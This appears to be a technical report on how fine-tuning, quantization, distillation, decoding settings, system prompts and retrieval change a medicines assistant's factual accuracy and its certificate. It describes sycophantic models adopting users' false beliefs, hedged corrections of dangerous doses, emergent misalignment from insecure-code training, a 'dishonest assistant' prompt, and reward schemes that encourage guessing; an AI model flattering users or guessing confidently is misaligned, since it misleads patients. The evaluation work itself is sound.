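Some updates reduce false answers, often by making the model refuse more. Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers in their training data to "I don't know" for facts the model didn't already know. The resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model that answered every question got 43.0% right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions.

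Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims instead. Their method splits each training reply into separate claims, asks the original model about each one several times, and rewrites the reply without the claims the model cannot consistently recall. They then asked Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the rewritten replies for biographies of 500 people, and compared these with biographies from a copy trained on the original replies.

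| | Original replies | Unknown claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of claims | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but the number of supported claims also halved. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the comparison model had invented things. Another method, training the model on its own unchecked answers, gave no improvement.

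Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can encourage or discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores −1. A guess with probability p of being right then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than refusing however small p is. If a refusal scores 0 instead, guessing is better only when p is above one half. *TruthRL* (2025) compared these two ways of scoring refusals. The model almost stopped refusing when refusals scored −1, but kept refusing a meaningful share of questions when they scored 0. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement training could cut refusals of unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals.

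Rewards can also depend on whether outside evidence supports an answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training with such rewards reduced hallucination more than fine-tuning on well-supported answers or training the model to prefer them. The latter two methods helped only modestly.

A model that has clearly improved may well deserve a certificate, but it needs a new one, because the old certificate names the exact weights tested. The update may also have introduced new errors. Suppose further training corrects 50 of the medicines assistant's 60 false answers but introduces 30 false answers to questions it used to get right. The total falls to 40, or 2% of the 2,000 questions. But the two versions disagree on 80 questions, or 4%, which is too many for the disagreement rule to carry the certificate over, and the 30 new errors could include a dangerous overdose. The old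 certificate also records that the assistant refused no questions, which would no longer be true if it were trained to abstain.

### Whether the size of an update predicts the damage

The experiments give little support for a rule exempting small updates from retesting, whether "small" refers to data, computing power or changes in the weights.

The amount of fine-tuning data poorly predicts its effect because the content matters so much. The warm and cold models were trained on the same number of conversations, but only the warm ones became consistently less accurate. Training on a million facts about coded places did less damage than training on 10,000 about places with realistic names. Very small datasets can also have large effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour that training on insecure code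 had caused.

The effects of editing are similarly irregular. *KLOD* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that damage grows as edits accumulate, and suggests that small shifts in the model's output probabilities add up. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern when it applied ROME to models that generate text differently from most chatbots. The score for preserving unrelated answers fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, then recovered to about 73% after 100.

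Training compute, which some legal rules use as a threshold, is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' data. With training sets of the same size, extending training from the early stopping point to 50 passes lowered overall accuracy by 0.5 points when the examples were all well known and by 11.7 points when they were all unknown.

The size of the weight change is also an unreliable predictor of changed answers. Kaplan and colleagues tried to protect old facts by penalising movement of the weights, but accuracy on those facts was close to what ordinary fine-tuning gave unless the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning new ones. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities instead cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. This fits the earlier finding that KL divergence tracks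 changed answers.

Findings on model size are inconsistent. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and susceptibility, Betley and colleagues saw more misbehaviour in more capable models, and the smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments resisted damage best.

More promising predictors compare the new material with what the model already contains. The overlap that Kaplan and colleagues measured can be seen before training starts, and Su found that the relationship between the deleted material and the test questions was the best sign in advance of damage from unlearning. Both could help an assessor decide which facts to retest first, but neither gives a limit in percentage points to compare with the assistant's margin of 1.3.

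## Experiments on quantization, distillation and decoding settings

The company hosting the medicines assistant can change its answers without training it further. It can quantize the model, replace it with a distilled one or adjust the decoding settings, and customers would still see the same name.

### How rounding changes an answer

Developers usually release a language model with 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so converting the model to 4 bits requires heavy rounding. One simple method divides the weights into small groups and stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, with one shared scale per group. In the group below, the largest weight is 1.40, so the scale is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2.

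| Original weight | 0.31 | −0.82 | 0.07 | 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the scale | 1.55 | −4.1 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Stored whole number | 2 | −4 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight after rounding | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0 | 1.40 |

The rounding error is at most half the scale, or 0.1. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and the largest possible error falls to about 0.006. A single large weight makes 4-bit rounding much worse. If the last weight were 14 instead of 1.40, the scale would be 2 and the other three weights would all round to zero. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantization methods, try to limit such damage by running sample text through the model to work out which rounding errors matter most.

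Suppose the model scores a false answer by adding up these four weights, which gives 0.96 before rounding and 1.00 after. If the true answer scores 0.98 both times, rounding makes the model switch from the true answer to the false one. The model would still choose a true answer that scored 1.50, so rounding first changes the answers when their scores are nearly tied.

### Changed answers behind a steady score

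Average accuracy can hide these flips. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on a range of chat models. Accuracy on seven standard tests changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Only one scheme, an 8-bit one, caused few flips.

Accuracy held steady because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers were easier to change because the original's preferred answer tended to have a smaller lead when it was wrong. With four options per question, a third or more of the changes to wrong answers corrected them.

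The medicines assistant could not count on such an offset because it has so few wrong answers to correct. At the same rates, it would lose 97 of its 1,940 right answers and correct at most 8 of its 60 wrong ones, so its error rate would rise from 3% to more than 7%. An assistant this accurate would probably have larger leads and change fewer answers, since Dutta and colleagues saw fewer flips on easier tests, but most of its flips would probably still be from right to wrong.

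*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) explains why equal accuracy cannot guarantee equal behaviour. If a negative flip is an answer that was right before the change and wrong after it, then

change in error rate = share of negative flips − share of corrected answers

and a difference of zero is compatible with many of both. On open factual questions, the two do not seem to balance. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), several models answered the same 2,000 trivia questions before and after their intermediate values were rounded to 4 bits. Each lost 139 to 164 right answers and gained only 44 to 58, a net loss of 4 to 6 points. An open question has countless wrong answers, so a random change rarely lands on the right one.

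Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons accuracy was identical, but in 128 of those the two versions still got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count. To show that accuracy has moved by no more than m, a tester needs roughly

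6.18 · d / m²

questions, where d is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other wrong. This gives an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% risk of error, provided that accuracy hasn't really changed. If d were 5% for the medicines assistant, showing that its error rate had moved by no more than 1.3 points would take about 1,830 questions, nearly as many as the original test.

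### Bit width, method and model size

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, counted the answers that quantization changed in two models that choose from fixed options, one with 9 billion weights and the other with 27 billion. Of 2,400 answers, 0.9% to 2.1% changed at 8 bits and 3.5% to 5.8% at 4 bits. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model got 436 answers wrong that had been right before, but its net loss was six because it also corrected some wrong answers. Under the disagreement rule, only the 8-bit format that changed fewer answers, of the two tested, would fit within the assistant's 1.3-point margin, and only before allowing for sampling error.

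Developers report small average losses for large models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an 8-bit version kept 99.93% of the original's median benchmark score and a 4-bit version kept 98.98%. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 375 billion weights stayed within 0.7 points of the original on every test at 8 bits, while one with 7 billion lost 1.2 points on average. In one of its comparisons, storing weights in 4 bits barely lowered scores unless the intermediate values were also reduced to 4 bits, which is what lets the newest chips calculate faster. These are mostly tests of general ability, though, and averages could hide many flips.

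Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested truthfulness directly. They asked models to judge simple statements such as "The city of Jilin is in China", and had GPT-4o mark their answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Simple statements judged correctly | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: informative |
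|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 97.2% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 95.1% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 96.8% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2-bit, AQLM-PV 1x16 | 85.1% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| 2-bit, AQLM-PV 2x8 | 68.5% | 56.2% | 29.1% |

"I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. One 2-bit version gave informative answers much more often while keeping nearly the same truthfulness score. A count of false answers would miss this change. The 4-bit versions here lost less than a point of truthfulness, but 4-bit versions of an older model, Llama-2-13B, lost more than three.

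Quantized versions of a model with the same number of bits can differ widely in accuracy. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to judge pairs of statements joined by "and", the original scored 91.8%, a 4-bit GPTQ version 93.4% and a 4-bit AWQ version 73.7%. Results also depend on the sample of text used in the rounding procedure. In Singh's experiment, changing that sample reversed the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ in five of eight comparisons. Training a model to tolerate rounding does not guarantee that it will stay as truthful. In one of two memory experiments in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the odds of hallucinating were 2.6 times as high for a 12-billion-weight Gemma model trained this way as for its ordinary counterpart.

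Larger models are generally affected less. The 2-bit method that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on simple statements by 12 points lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by less than one. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) also found fewer flips in larger reward models, which pick the better of two answers, although their accuracy showed no such pattern.

### Rare facts and misleading questions

Compression may affect rare facts more than common ones. In the trivia experiment with 4-bit intermediate values, the first facts the models lost were those that few other models knew. Two experiments on models that keep some of their knowledge in a separate lookup table mostly support this pattern. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) found that new errors were more common on less popular subjects. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), reducing the table to one-bit precision lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 6.2 points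 on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. A Qwen model's score also fell least on the most popular quarter, but its largest drop was not on the least popular quarter.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a test of eleven compression methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. The models lost more of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about less popular ones. The conflict may come from the models or the methods, and until someone resolves it, an assessor would do well to test everyday painkillers and rarely prescribed drugs separately.

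Quantization seems especially likely to damage small models' recall of exact wording. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a model with 410 million weights lost a little under half of its general ability when quantized to 4 bits, but nearly three-quarters of its ability to recite memorised passages. Recalling an exact dose limit may be closer to recitation than to general ability.

Fu and colleagues also varied the instructions placed before each statement. Neutral instructions and instructions to be honest gave stable results, while "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies" often led quantized models to give false answers. The 16-bit originals also gave false answers under this instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes a model easier to mislead, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a weakness of quantized models. *The Vulnerability Window* offers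 better evidence that quantization has a larger effect when the material is misleading. It changed up to 12–13% of the reward models' decisions on comparisons designed to fool them, compared with a few per cent on easy chat, probably because the hard decisions were already close.

### Distillation

The original model's certificate does not cover a distilled version. In a common form of distillation, a new model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the original (the teacher) gives each possible next word. The student can learn to answer as confidently as the teacher without learning all the facts behind the answers.

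Suppose the teacher can answer 95 of 100 questions about medicines and declines the other five, while the student can answer only 70. If the student perfectly copies the teacher's choices about which questions to answer, it will also answer 95, and 25 of those answers will be guesses. The teacher's refusals reflect gaps in its own knowledge, so copying them does not teach the student to decline the 25 questions that only the teacher can answer. As with fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, the training rewards confident answers that the model cannot support.

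*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found this pattern in questions that student models had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions in particular, the students had often copied overconfidence that their teachers had acquired in reward training. The analysis covered selected failures, sorted with the help of an AI judge, so it does not show how common the problem is.

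A system might abstain when its repeated answers to a question conflict, but distillation can weaken this warning sign. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that standard distillation makes a student's outputs vary too little, while separately trained students of the same teacher still differ from one another. A distilled version of the medicines assistant that relied on this sign might therefore decline too rarely. Test results from one student would also be a poor guide to how another behaves.

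Distillation can also weaken factual recall when the teacher is uncertain. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that, for the facts the teacher was least sure of, distillation pushed students towards the correct answer about half as strongly as ordinary training on the text did, and students recalled fewer of those facts. A distilled assistant could therefore score well on reasoning tests while recalling fewer facts about medicines.

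Some researchers expect distillation to reduce hallucination. Ordinary training treats one next word as the only correct choice, while a teacher's probabilities show that several may be reasonable. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that learning from these probabilities should make a student less overconfident. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) improved one small student's factuality score, as rated by an AI judge, by 1.5 points over an earlier distillation method, but the student still scored only 21 out of 100. Whether a student is more or less factual than its teacher seems to depend heavily on the teacher and the training method, so the only way to find out for a particular model is to run a new test.

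### Temperature and sampling rules

If a model gives possible answer i a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum covers all possible answers. (Real systems apply this to one token at a time.) Suppose the model gives a true answer 80% and a false one 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the false answer's share falls to about 6%, and at 2 it rises to 33%. At zero, it never appears. But if the false answer starts with 60%, a temperature of zero produces it every time.

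Lowering the temperature therefore helps on questions where the model is more likely to give a true answer and hurts where it is more likely to give a false one. These effects can cancel out. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in each model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

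*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this, because accuracy fell in every model as temperature rose, by more than 60% in some small ones. But it tested only questions the models had already answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly rise. An assessor needs to know how temperature affects accuracy across all questions.

Temperature can have a larger effect when models answer from documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, but for most models it could also increase the rate of invented answers. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the typical gap between the best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, which is more than the assistant's margin, and it reached 8.8 points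 for Llama-3.2-3B. Older models can be even more sensitive. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity of Falcon-7B's answers to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while most other models' scores moved by 0.02 or less.

Top-p sampling also limits which words can appear, by discarding the least likely ones once the others reach a set share of the probability. At top-p 0.75, for example, it would discard the 20% answer above. Fu and colleagues tested DoLa, a decoding method that compares predictions from different layers of the model. Without changing any weights, it raised the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B's share of truthful answers from 60.1% to 64.1%, a bigger change than 4-bit rounding caused.

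### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often let users choose how much. More reasoning does not reliably improve factual answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5-mini's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Grok-3 mini's ratio fell by 4.4%. Much of the change came from abstention, because models hallucinated more when extra reasoning led them to attempt questions they had previously declined, and less when it led them to decline.

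Later tests show smaller effects. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a defined artificial world. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% to 5.0% of its questions at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to around 8% with it, which would fit within the assistant's margin. But its rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to as much as 27.1%. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that do not exist. It found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but no steady rise as the same model reasoned for longer.

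### Different answers from identical settings

Even with the same weights and a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A small rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied words the model chooses.

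This order is usually not random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server may split up its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling, so a customer can get different answers to the same question at busy and quiet times. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of that work, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies in 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. With calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

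Hardware and number formats can also change a model's measured accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 points, or fewer than three problems. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On a set of 500 problems, the four models' standard deviations in BF16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

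A change in wording often doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and 49% to 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and test. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs, only 26.2% matched exactly between the two formats, but 97.6% had the same pass-or-fail result. On maths problems, however, 19% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

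Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several of these effects on the 2,400 fixed-choice questions they had used for quantization. The figures are the shares of answers that changed:

| Change | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the llama.cpp server | 0% | 0% |
| Restarting the vLLM server, 16-bit version | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restarting the vLLM server, 8-bit version | 0.21% | 0% |
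| Restarting the vLLM server, 4-bit version | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Switching to different serving software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Processing eight questions at a time instead of one | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Using a different calculation routine for some layers | 0.42% | 0.58% |

Open-ended chat varies far more, as Usama and Qadir's re-batching test showed. Under the disagreement rule, just restarting a 4-bit version could use up 0.9 of the assistant's 1.3 points. But there is no reason to expect the restarted server to be less accurate, since neither start is the original and answers should change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. To account for this variation, an assessor can run the test on several starts and at several levels of load, then certify the error rate across all of them.

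### What to record and what can change

These experiments suggest that a certificate should record:

- the exact compressed weight file, including the sample text used to make it, and the number format of the intermediate values;
- temperature, top-p and any special decoding method;
- the reasoning setting, the limit on output length and the average amount of reasoning actually used in the test;
- the serving software and its version, the calculation routines, the type and number of chips, and the range of batch sizes.

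The amount of reasoning needs its own entry because models do not necessarily use the budget a caller requests, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that switches that turn reasoning on or off, and the effort levels of the gpt-oss models, also alter the template or system prompt, so changing the setting can change hidden instructions.

Restarting llama.cpp was the only change in these experiments that left every output identical, though this was tested on only two models and one type of machine. Using 8-bit storage in large models, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 in the four recent open models, and changing the reasoning setting in GPT-5.5 altered some answers but had little measurable effect on average accuracy. A certificate could allow such changes if the assessor had tested the assistant across the whole permitted range. Two-bit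 storage and distillation need a new test. So does 4-bit storage, because it changed several per cent of answers even where average accuracy held up, and that is too many for the assistant's certificate to carry over under the disagreement rule.

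## Experiments on system prompts, retrieval and tools

The pharmacy chain doesn't control how the host rounds the weights, but it writes the system prompt, chooses the documents the assistant can search and connects tools such as a dose calculator. Changing any of these leaves the weight file and its hash unchanged. In experiments that hold the weights fixed and vary only the prompt, documents or tools, error rates often change by more than the assistant's 1.3-point margin.

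### Instructions to be brief

Many system prompts ask for short answers because they cost less to produce and are easier to read on a phone. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, found that asking for short answers can make models worse at resisting misinformation. It tested 17 leading models with questions based partly on satire and other unreliable material. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. The plan was fictional, and a good answer would point this out.

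The researchers asked the questions under several neutral system prompts and several that demanded short answers, and a panel of three other models judged the responses. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with scores falling by up to 20%. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that corrections need more room. The model has to reject the premise, explain the mistake and supply the right facts, while going along with the question takes one sentence.

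The questions were designed to mislead, so the result does not show that brevity causes errors on straightforward questions. Brevity could help the medicines assistant, because its certificate counts an answer as false if it contains any false claim, and a shorter answer contains fewer claims. But a customer who asks "Now that the limit is ten a day, can I take them all at once?" needs to be told that the limit is wrong, and a brief answer may leave that out.

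Giskard repeated its tests in December 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports no significant gain in factuality over the same companies' flagship models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at refuting a false claim when the user stated it directly, but no better when the question assumed it was true.

### Warm and expert personas

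Other prompts give the assistant a personality. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested two models with eight system prompts ranging from direct to extremely warm. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 73.2% to 62.0%. Part of this drop may come from phrasing, because a reply had to match the reference answer to be marked correct. Of the eight prompts, the one that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best trivia score.

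The same warm prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to work through the problem. But the model's score on medical reasoning halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%, and a pharmacy that tested the prompt only on maths would have missed this drop.

Shi and colleagues also question whether warmth caused the accuracy losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations without changing the tone, and accuracy often fell at least as much as it did with warm rewriting. On trivia, though, the warm version did worse than the neutral one in two of the three models. Both the tone and the additional training seem to lower accuracy, and their relative effects vary from model to model.

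The medicines assistant's system prompt might naturally open with "You are an experienced pharmacist." Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even a minimal expert persona lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. They suspect that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that expert personas had no reliable effect on accuracy on hard academic questions, but that personas with little knowledge, such as a young child, often reduced it.

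Deployers still have good reasons to use personas. In Hu and colleagues' tests, telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. A pharmacy might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in return, but its certificate would then need to be based on a test with that persona.

A prompt written to protect facts can reduce the number of facts a model gives. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examined the advice that six models gave to different kinds of people who wanted to stop smoking. A prompt meant to guarantee everyone the essential facts mostly worked, making the advice more consistent across users. But Grok 4.3, whose answers had been long and full of facts, shortened them so much that they contained fewer facts in total, a loss that would not show up in a count of false answers.

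*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that varying the prompt produced inconsistent answers to the same items on factual benchmarks, including a medical one. Even a small edit to the system prompt therefore counts as a change to the certified baseline. The pharmacy can run the old and new prompts on the same questions and apply the disagreement rule, but the answers will be hard to compare if the edit changes the style of every one. The pharmacy also cannot assume that a prompt tested on one model will work the same way on the next.

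### Users who are sure of something false

The customer also writes part of the model's input. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false claims to the models in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to reject a claim when the user sounded sure of it, and accuracy fell by up to 15%. Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama were less affected, according to Dora, which suggests that developers can reduce this weakness through training.

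More recent tests find the same problem on ordinary factual questions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared answers to real search queries with and without a mistaken belief from the user. All three models sometimes adopted the user's mistake. DeepSeek without reasoning switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one most often, at a measured rate of 12.1%. Only Doubao with reasoning kept almost the same overall share of correct answers.

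A prompt's tone can affect accuracy even when the user makes no false claim. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found this effect on questions with a single right answer, but the effect differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral wording, while the smaller Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate wording.

Suppose one in ten of the pharmacy's customers states a false belief, and this raises the assistant's error rate on their questions by 15 percentage points. The overall error rate then rises by 1.5 points, which is more than the margin. The certificate accounts for this increase if the test questions keep the customers' own words. If an assessor rewrites "I'm sure it's ten a day, so can I have two more?" as "What is the daily limit?", the question no longer contains the false belief that causes the error.

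A correction can also be too vague to be useful. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often mix agreement with disagreement when a user asserts something false, which makes the correction easy to miss. The medicines assistant might tell the customer that many people find ten tablets helpful, that everyone is different and that the leaflet gives a limit of eight. None of this contradicts the leaflet, so the answer passes, but the customer may well take ten. The assessor could separately count answers that don't clearly correct a dangerous assumption.

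### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical retrieval system for medicine leaflets works in five steps:

1. Software cuts each leaflet into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. These lists form the index.
3. When a customer asks a question, the system turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the closest passages.
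4. A ranking rule puts these in order, and the system adds the top few to the model's input.
5. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

With web search, a search engine takes over the first four steps, and the model often writes the search query itself.

Suppose a customer with kidney disease asks how many tablets she can take in a day. The system can fail in several separate ways:

- Nothing relevant found: the search returns the storage instructions.
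- False or outdated source: it returns an old leaflet with a limit that the manufacturer has since lowered.
- Correct source misread: the leaflet gives one limit for healthy adults and another for people with kidney disease, and the model picks the wrong one.
- Unsupported citation: the model answers from memory and cites a leaflet that does not mention kidneys.

These failures need different remedies. Better search helps with missing passages, an outdated leaflet needs replacing, and a misreading may need a better model. An unsupported citation is the hardest to classify because the answer may still be true. If it is, it would pass under the example certificate, even though the customer could not confirm it from the source.

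### Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. For example, a leaflet might warn that people with kidney disease need a lower dose without saying how much lower. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a program can do it. The paper's best automatic rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

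The researchers then measured how often models answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or declined to answer. Giving the models passages improved overall performance but made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Some of this is expected, since a model should answer once retrieval gives it the information. But models also answered when the passages were insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The gap may overstate the effect if questions with poor passages also tend to be harder. Still, a model that would have said "I don't know" may become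 more confident when it sees any text on the subject. Even with sufficient passages, models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they declined.

Forcing a system to decline whenever its passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models still got 35–62% of such questions right, sometimes by filling the gap from memory and sometimes by guessing on questions with only two possible answers. Joren and colleagues did better with a simple statistical model that predicted wrong answers from the rater's verdict and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. The system then declined the riskiest questions, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%, depending on the language model. Training models to say "I don't know" was less successful, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

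These models date from 2024 and newer ones may decline more sensibly, but the distinction gives an assessor a useful way to split the error rate. If s is the share of questions with sufficient passages, e₁ the error rate on those questions and e₀ the rate on the rest, then

error rate = s · e₁ + (1 − s) · e₀

Suppose the medicines assistant finds sufficient passages for 95% of questions, with an error rate of 2% on those and 22% on the others. Its overall error rate is 1.9% + 1.1% = 3%. If the pharmacy reorganises its leaflets and the share of questions with sufficient passages falls to 85%, the overall rate rises to 1.7% + 3.3% = 5%, although the model's error rate on each kind of question hasn't changed. An automatic rater could track this share every week without marking by pharmacists. The rater would sometimes be wrong, but a sudden fall in the share would be a good reason to retest.

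### When the documents and the model's memory disagree

Suppose the model learned a limit of eight tablets in training and the retrieved leaflet gives six. The assistant should follow the leaflet if it is current and ignore it if it is wrong, but the model often cannot reliably tell which is the case. How far it should trust its documents depends on how often they are right. Suppose the documents conflict with what the model learned on 100 questions, and one of the two is right each time. If the documents are right on 90, a model that always follows them makes 10 errors. If the pharmacy then adds websites that are right on only 40 out of 100 such questions, a model that always follows the websites makes 60 errors.

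Deference to documents may be closely related to deference to users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that any new claim in the input might make a model give up a correct answer, whether or not the claim comes from the user. Its experiment adds a false statement to factual questions and varies the source given for the statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Trusting textbooks more than friends is generally sensible, but a retrieved web page can look as authoritative as a textbook.

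A certificate test can measure this balance only if it includes questions on which memory and documents disagree. The assessor can create such conflicts, for example by putting an altered leaflet in a test copy of the index, and count how often the assistant repeats the altered dose. Repeating these questions after an update also matters, because the balance changed in Anand's edited model while its MMLU score stayed the same.

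### The same models with search on and off

The cleanest way to measure the effect of search is to run one model on the same questions with and without it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models on a benchmark of difficult conversations. Each conversation began with a question about law, research, medical guidelines or programming, and another model then asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an AI judge looked up and read the sources. The table gives hallucination rates.

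| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

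Search reduced the average rate for both models and halved it for Claude. GPT's rate rose slightly on legal cases and Claude's on programming, but both increases could be due to chance because each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

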